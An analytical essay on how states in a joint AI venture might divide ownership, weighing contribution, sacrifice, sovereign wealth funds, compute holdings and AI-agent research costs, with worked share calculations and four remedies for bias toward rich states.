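These methods assume that people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how much of the company's research its AI agents could do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that from March to October, the share of tasks researchers assigned to the agents that they completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to hand over.

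Agents are also much better at some work than at other work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A researcher's value therefore depends on what she does. If Priya mostly watches training runs, the venture could replace much of her work at the price of an agent. But if she chooses which experiments to run, agents may make her more valuable, because she can try more of her ideas. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, but in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

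Running the agents can cost more than employing the researcher. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Over 240 working days, that comes to $576,000, or about seven times Priya's British salary. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, which would be $5.5 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below list price, but a venture without its own frontier model might have to pay close to list price.

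If Britain's 100 researchers each used agents at the median rate, the agents would cost $288 million over five years. If the other states paid this on top of their $2 billion and Britain got credit only for salaries, Britain would own 1.7% of the venture. If Britain paid for the agents as well as the salaries, it would own 14.1%.

The members also have to avoid crediting the same contribution twice. If A gets credit for the computing at its market price, and Britain gets credit for everything its researchers produce with it, the venture counts the computing's contribution twice. The Shapley value would divide the joint gain between them, but the members would have to estimate what each could do without the other. It would be simpler to give A credit for the computing and compare Britain's researchers with ordinary researchers who have the same computing budget. Britain would then get credit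 at the ordinary rate, plus extra if its researchers did better.

Whatever rates the members choose, they would have to revise them often. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes how quickly the value of this use has been growing. Three more doublings would raise the median from $2,400 a day to $19,200, so a five-year treaty based on October's figures would soon be out of date.

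Eventually the venture's own models may supply ideas as well. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a venture's first model does most of the design of its second, the states that built the first model should presumably get credit for that design in proportion to what they contributed to the first. If a state joined later and sent only researchers, they would have less and less work that could earn it a share.

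## Why the rule favors rich states and sovereign wealth funds

Even if the members could value every chip and researcher accurately, the contribution rule would give most of the venture to states that were already rich. Suppose a rich state, R, has 5 million people and a national income of $500 billion a year, and a poor state, P, has 200 million people and an income of $400 billion. R resembles Norway, and P's economy is about the size of Pakistan's. If each pays 1% of its income, R contributes $5 billion and P $4 billion, so R owns 56% of the venture and P 44%.

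R also has a sovereign wealth fund worth $2 trillion. If it adds 1% of the fund to its payment, it pays $25 billion in total and owns 86% of the venture. That is $5,000 per person, compared with $20 in P, so R's share per person is 250 times as large as P's. To match R's payment, P would have to pay 6.25% of its national income.

Leaving funds aside, the percentage that states pay doesn't affect their shares as long as they all pay the same one. Write Y_i for state i's national income and t for the fraction of it that every state pays. Then

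s_i = tY_i / Σ(tY) = Y_i / ΣY

If every state pays the same fraction of its income, each owns the venture in proportion to the size of its economy. Raising the payment from 1% to 5% would bring in five times as much money but leave P's share at 44%.

### What 1% costs a poor state

Paying 1% of national income is also harder for P than for R. Suppose R's government collects 40% of national income in taxes and P's collects 12%. The payment then takes 2.5% of R's tax revenue and 8.3% of P's. Borrowing is also more expensive for P. If lenders charge R 3% a year and P 9%, repaying $10 billion in equal installments over twenty years costs R a total of about $13.4 billion and P about $21.9 billion. The contribution rule would credit each with $10 billion.

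Exchange rates can also distort shares, since the members would presumably convert payments into dollars at market rates. If P's currency fell by 20% just before it paid, its 1% of income would count as $3.2 billion and its share would drop from 44% to 39%, even though its taxpayers gave up as much as before.

Market rates also don't reflect what money buys inside P. If most things cost a third as much there as in R, P's $4 billion could have paid for as many teachers and clinics at home as $12 billion would in R. Economists can correct for this with purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which money buys the same goods in both countries. At that rate, P would get credit for $12 billion to R's $5 billion and would own 71% of the venture.

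But chips cost roughly the same everywhere, so P's payment still buys the venture only $4 billion worth. Market exchange rates better measure what the money does for the venture, while purchasing power parity is closer to measuring what P's people give up to make the payment. To choose between them, the members have to decide which of these makes a state deserve a share.

### The largest funds

A sovereign wealth fund lets a government pay without raising taxes or borrowing. Norway's fund, the largest, held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Universal Asset Owners' *The World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Funds (2026)* (2026) converts this to about $2.3 trillion. Norway has 5.6 million people (Fortune, 2025), so the fund holds about $410,000 per person.

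The table below compares it with other large funds. The figures for Norway, Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Qatar come from Universal Asset Owners (Qatar's is from its page *Sovereign Wealth Funds*). The rest come from Caproasia (2026). The last column uses rounded populations.

| Owner | Fund | Assets | Assets per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Government Pension Fund Global | $2.3 trillion | $410,000 |
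| Abu Dhabi | ADIA | $1.1 trillion | $270,000 |
| Kuwait | KIA | $1 trillion | $200,000 |
| Qatar | QIA | $580 billion | $190,000 |
| Singapore | GIC | $1.1 trillion | $180,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | PIF | $1.15 trillion | $33,000 |
| Indonesia | Danantara | $1 trillion | $3,500 |
| China | SAFE Investment Company and CIC | $3.26 trillion | $2,300 |

The Gulf states would look even richer if wealth were measured per citizen rather than per resident, because many of their residents are foreign workers. Only about one in eight people in Qatar is a citizen, so its fund comes to roughly $1.5 million per citizen.

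Universal Asset Owners reports that at least five of the ten largest funds don't publish their size, so some of these totals are guesses. Its figure for Singapore's GIC is about $160 billion higher than Caproasia's, which is more than the $100 billion that A, B and C put into their venture.

Payments that would strain most governments are small for funds of this size. Norway's fund made a profit of 2.36 trillion kroner (roughly $240 billion) in 2025, according to Commonwealth Bank's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund earned $A350 billion in 2025* (2026). That is enough to pay for A, B and C's venture twice. In the third quarter of 2026 the fund lost 0.5%, which its deputy head described as close to zero in a press release that NRK quotes. For a $2.3 trillion fund, that is a loss of more than $11 billion, which is larger than C's entire contribution.

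Governments can't spend all of this money at once, though. Saudi Arabia's fund keeps 80% of its assets inside the kingdom (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia’s PIF rises to 5th among world’s largest sovereign wealth funds*, 2026), which leaves about $230 billion abroad. Norway's fund largely tracks stock indexes, so its managers would probably need new instructions before putting billions into a joint AI venture.

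### Buying early and buying again

Several of these states already own parts of private AI companies. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* describes MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investment firm, as a backer of three competing developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. MGX already held a stake in Anthropic when it helped lead a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. It joined the next round, of $65 billion, and bought more in November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. By November 19 the stake had gained about $20 billion.

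Singapore is another large investor. Its fund GIC jointly led the February round with the investment firm Coatue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). TechNode Global reports that GIC also helped lead the $65 billion round and that Singapore's other fund, Temasek, joined it. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC doesn't plan to sell now that anyone can buy the shares. Qatar's fund also increased its investment in Anthropic during the $65 billion round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

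Norway can end up owning shares in AI companies without deciding to, because its sovereign wealth fund holds on average 1.5% of all listed stocks, according to Commonwealth Bank. Anthropic was worth just under $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 1.5% stake would be worth about $27 billion.

Anthropic's history also shows why it helps to pay quickly. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, a billion dollars bought 0.26% of it. At the November valuation, the same sum bought less than 0.06%. A sovereign wealth fund can commit the money in weeks, while a government that needs a vote in parliament may take most of a year. Here, that delay would have reduced the government's share by almost four fifths.

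Owners have to keep paying if they want to avoid dilution. Suppose a state owned 1% of Anthropic before February and bought nothing in either of the next two rounds. Both valuations include the new money, so the state's share would fall to

1% × (350 / 380) × (900 / 965) = 0.86%

if those rounds were the only source of new shares. Staying at 1% would have cost $300 million in the first round and $650 million in the second. The state that bought nothing would still have grown richer, because 0.86% of $965 billion is far more than 1% of $350 billion. But if the shares carried votes, it would have lost influence to owners who could afford to buy again.

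A joint AI venture could have the same effect through its own profits. Go back to the case where R and P pay 1% of income and hold $5 billion and $4 billion of the venture. Suppose every dollar invested earns 10% a year, which the venture pays out as profit. R doesn't need the money, so it buys new shares with it at the current price. P spends its profit on schools. After n years R owns

5 × 1.1^n / (5 × 1.1^n + 4)

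of the venture, which is 76% after ten years and 89% after twenty. R's treasury hasn't paid anything since the first day. One could say that R deserves the extra shares because it went without the profit, but a state with no urgent needs at home can do that much more easily.

### Where the chips are

The United States has no federal sovereign wealth fund, but it has most of the world's AI computing power. Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint of November 2025 puts the US share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The US and Chinese figures match a count of large clusters of chips for May 2025 by the research group Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that this count covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of global capacity, and that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds.

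Newer estimates use customs records instead. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share seems to be growing. It was 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), which cites the same research. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips supply roughly a third of China's computing power.

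Europe seems unlikely to catch up soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5% of the world's computing power in 2031.

If members contributed chips, their shares could be even more unequal than if they contributed money. In October 2025, the clusters that Abecassis and colleagues counted had as much computing power as 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. If each country contributed a tenth of its computing power, the United States would own 78% of the venture, China 17% and the other six less than 6% between them. The combined national income of those six is about two thirds of America's, so they would own a much larger share if every member paid the same fraction of its income in cash.

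A government can't contribute chips to the venture just because they are in its country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Washington would have to rent chips from them, and Japan could in principle rent the same chips at the same price. American ownership helps Washington most when chips are scarce, because Washington can restrict exports and may be able to persuade American companies to serve the venture first.

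### Do larger contributions simply deserve more?

A defender of the contribution rule can accept all of this but deny that it counts against an argument from desert. R's $25 billion buys the venture 6.25 times as many chips as P's $4 billion. If states deserve shares for helping to produce a result, R seems to deserve a share 6.25 times as large as P's, which is what the rule gives it.

On this view, people who dislike the result care about something other than desert, such as equality or need. They could still be right, because even if R deserves 86% of the venture, the members could be justified in giving it less.

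P might also have a complaint about desert if it never had a fair opportunity to contribute. If one runner has to start 50 meters behind another and narrowly loses, the result doesn't show who ran better. P could say that its $4 billion likewise doesn't show how much it was willing to do for the venture.

The defender can reply that a joint AI venture isn't a race, and that people can deserve rewards for contributions that luck made possible, such as Bill Gates's. This reply works if states deserve shares for what they achieve, but not if they deserve them for how much they were willing to give up, because a rich state can pay a large sum without giving up much.

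### Sacrifice and the widow's coins

Sacrifice is the size of a contribution relative to the contributor's means. The best-known case for rewarding it comes from the Gospel of Mark. Jesus watches rich people put large sums into the temple treasury and a poor widow put in two small coins. He tells his disciples that she has given more than all the others, because they gave what they could spare and she gave all she had to live on.

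If sacrifice is the desert base, the members should divide each state's payment by its income before comparing it with the others:

s_i = (c_i / Y_i) / Σ(c / Y)

When R and P each pay 1% of income, this gives each 1 / (1 + 1), or half. The sizes of their economies no longer matter. If P paid 2% and R still paid 1%, P would get two thirds, although it would pay only $8 billion to R's $5 billion.

Dividing by income is a reasonable measure if losing 1% of income is equally bad for everyone. That would be true if well-being rose with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume for simplicity. Someone with income y who loses a fraction t of it then loses

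ln(y) − ln(y(1 − t)) = −ln(1 − t)

in well-being, and y has dropped out. But $20 may well matter more to someone living on $2,000 a year than $1,000 does to someone living on $100,000. If so, the formula gives P too little credit.

The formula also handles wealth badly. When R adds $20 billion from its fund, its payment rises to 5% of its income, so it gets 83% of the venture. That is almost as much as the 86% it gets under the contribution rule, although taking 1% from a $2 trillion fund hardly affects anybody in R. The members could correct this by counting the fund as part of R's means. R would then have paid 1% of its means ($25 billion out of $2.5 trillion), and R and P would each own half again.

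That correction may go too far, since a government can spend its income every year but its fund only once. If the members counted only the part of the fund that R could safely spend each year, say 3% or $60 billion, R's means would be $560 billion and its share would be about 82%. So R's share could be half or more than four fifths, depending on how the members count its fund.

Half each may also seem unfair to P, which has 40 times as many people as R. The members could multiply each state's sacrifice by its population, N_i:

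s_i = (N_i × c_i / Y_i) / Σ(N × c / Y)

If both pay 1% of income, P now gets 200 / 205 of the venture, or about 98%. R's $5 billion equals a year's average income for 50,000 of its people, while P's $4 billion equals a year's average income for 2 million of its people.

The population weight comes from the principle that everybody should count equally, wherever they live. It doesn't come from desert, because P doesn't make a greater sacrifice relative to its means just by having more people. Even if the people of P are the real deservers, and far more of them went without something, that would justify counting only the people who bore the cost. A population count also gives newborn babies and emigrants who return after the payment the same weight as taxpayers.

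There are more basic doubts about sacrifice as a reason to own something. A state could sacrifice a great deal and achieve nothing, for example by spending 5% of its income on chips that don't work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories based on effort usually require a worthwhile goal. Even a worthwhile goal isn't enough to justify a large share for a very small contribution. A third state, M, with 10,000 people and an income of $60 million, could pay 1% of its income, or $600,000, and get a third of the venture, as much as R or P. It is hard to believe that M deserves that share when its money might buy only about fifteen of the venture's chips.

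Hurka's view multiplies contribution by effort. If we count the fraction of income paid as effort, a state's claim is c_i × (c_i / Y_i). M then gets far less than a third because its contribution is tiny. But when P pays the same percentage as R, it gets the same share as under the contribution rule, because multiplying both contributions by 1% leaves the ratio at 5 to 4. P gains only by paying a larger fraction of its income than R does. If it paid 2% to R's 1%, it would get 76%, compared with 62% under the contribution rule. Hurka's view seems more plausible than rewarding sacrifice alone, since it gives some credit for generosity without ignoring what the money achieved.

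Ownership may also be the wrong reward for sacrifice. Jesus praises the widow for her gift, but he doesn't suggest that it entitles her to own the temple. Feinberg thought that what people deserve has to suit the reason they deserve it. If he was right, a state that made a large sacrifice to contribute might deserve admiration or help, rather than votes on when to release a model.

Some scholars read the story of the widow's offering as a criticism of the temple for taking her last coins, because just before it Jesus condemns religious teachers who devour widows' houses. Rewarding states for sacrifice raises a similar worry. If shares depended on the fraction of income a state paid, a poor government could gain influence by cutting spending on food and medicine, and the people who went hungry might never benefit from the shares.

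### Four remedies

The members could keep the contribution rule as a starting point and still reduce its bias toward rich states. The table below shows how four remedies would change P's position if R pays $25 billion, P pays $4 billion, and shares determine both profits and votes.

| Remedy | P's profit | P's votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% |
| Reserve 10% of shares and divide them by population | 22% | 22% |
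| Let no state cast more than half the votes | 14% | 50% |
| Accept no money from wealth funds | 44% | 44% |
| Lend P $21 billion to buy shares | 50% | 50% |

Reserved shares, like the 10% in Forethought's plan, are the simplest way to include states that can't pay at all. They don't help a state like P much unless the reserve is large. To give P half the venture, the members would have to reserve 43% of the shares and divide them by population.

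In October 2026, Anthropic committed a 5% stake to a fund for public benefit, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). At the company's November valuation, that stake is worth almost $90 billion, or only about $11 for each person in the world.

Reserving shares usually sets the desert argument aside, since the recipients get them because they are poor, numerous or likely to cause trouble if left out. A defender of desert could accept some reserved shares, but only if they reward contributions nobody has counted. If a model learned from text that people all over the world wrote for free, those people helped to produce it, and giving their countries shares would recognize that contribution. This wouldn't support dividing the shares by population, because some populations have written far more of the text than others.

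A cap on votes would limit R's power without reducing its profits. If a financial contribution deserves only a financial return, as seems plausible, the cap takes away nothing R deserves. If R's money did make it deserve 86% of the votes, the cap would give R less than it deserves in order to protect P.

A cap like Intelsat's 40% would have to apply to states, not individual funds, because a state can invest through more than one fund. Singapore has invested in Anthropic through both GIC and Temasek, and Abu Dhabi owns both ADIA and MGX. Funds can also cast votes bought with other people's money. MGX raised close to $50 billion for its AI fund, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that much of it came from outside investors. If a fund like that bought into a joint AI venture and its managers cast all the votes, Abu Dhabi would have more influence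 than it had paid for.

Limiting fund purchases would reduce R's advantage more directly. If the venture accepted no fund money, R would pay $5 billion and own 56%, but the venture would raise only $9 billion instead of $29 billion. R could also avoid the limit easily. It could pay the venture $25 billion out of taxes and use $20 billion from its fund to pay for the hospitals that those taxes would have covered. A limit on each state's total payment, such as 1% of its national income, would be harder to avoid.

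One could defend a limit on sovereign wealth funds as an adjustment to the desert argument if the fund's money was unearned, as much oil money arguably is. But a limit on all funds would also apply to money a country had saved from taxes over decades. A state that gave up consumption to build its fund could fairly object that the members were treating its savings worse than another state's borrowing.

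Another reason for limiting sovereign wealth funds is concern about who will have influence over AI. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, asks how a company that wants to keep AI away from repressive regimes can be part-owned by Abu Dhabi, which he calls a repressive dictatorship. This objection would be just as strong if Abu Dhabi had earned every dollar. It wouldn't apply to Norway, so it supports limits on certain governments more than limits on funds in general.

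Of the four remedies, only lending P the money increases P's contribution. Suppose R's fund lends P $21 billion at 4% interest, and P adds this to its own $4 billion. P then matches R's $25 billion and owns half of the venture. Repaying the loan over twenty years costs P about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.4% of its national income.

It isn't obvious that P deserves the shares it bought with borrowed money. R supplied $46 billion of the $50 billion that reached the venture, including the $21 billion it lent P. If the members traced every dollar to its source, R would own 92%. But P will repay R about $31 billion, including interest, so it would be odd to treat the loan as R's gift to the venture.

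Whether P or R deserves the shares should depend on the terms of the loan. If P has to repay from its taxes even when the venture fails, P has the better claim, because it chose to spend the money on the venture and its people will bear the cost. R already receives interest for lending, so giving it the shares as well would pay it twice. This kind of loan changes the desert argument because it lets a poor state make a contribution it couldn't otherwise afford.

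If P has to repay only out of the venture's profits, R has the better claim. P would lose only its own $4 billion if the venture failed, while R would lose $46 billion. P would have contributed little except its name to most of the purchase. The members might still want P to own half, but they would be ignoring what each state deserves. R also has the better claim if it forgives the loan later, because P then keeps shares that R paid for.

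Even with an ordinary loan, P hasn't borne most of the cost when it gets its shares. If states deserve things only for what they have already done, the members should hand over the shares P bought with the loan gradually, as it repays. After ten years of equal installments, P would have repaid only about 40% of the principal, so it would have little say in the early decisions, which may be the most important.

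A loan also exposes P to a risk that R can bear much more easily. If the venture fails, P's people will still owe the $31 billion, or about $155 each in a country where the average income is $2,000. Members who mainly want poor states to have a say would do better to reserve voting shares for them openly than to ask them to borrow to earn those shares.
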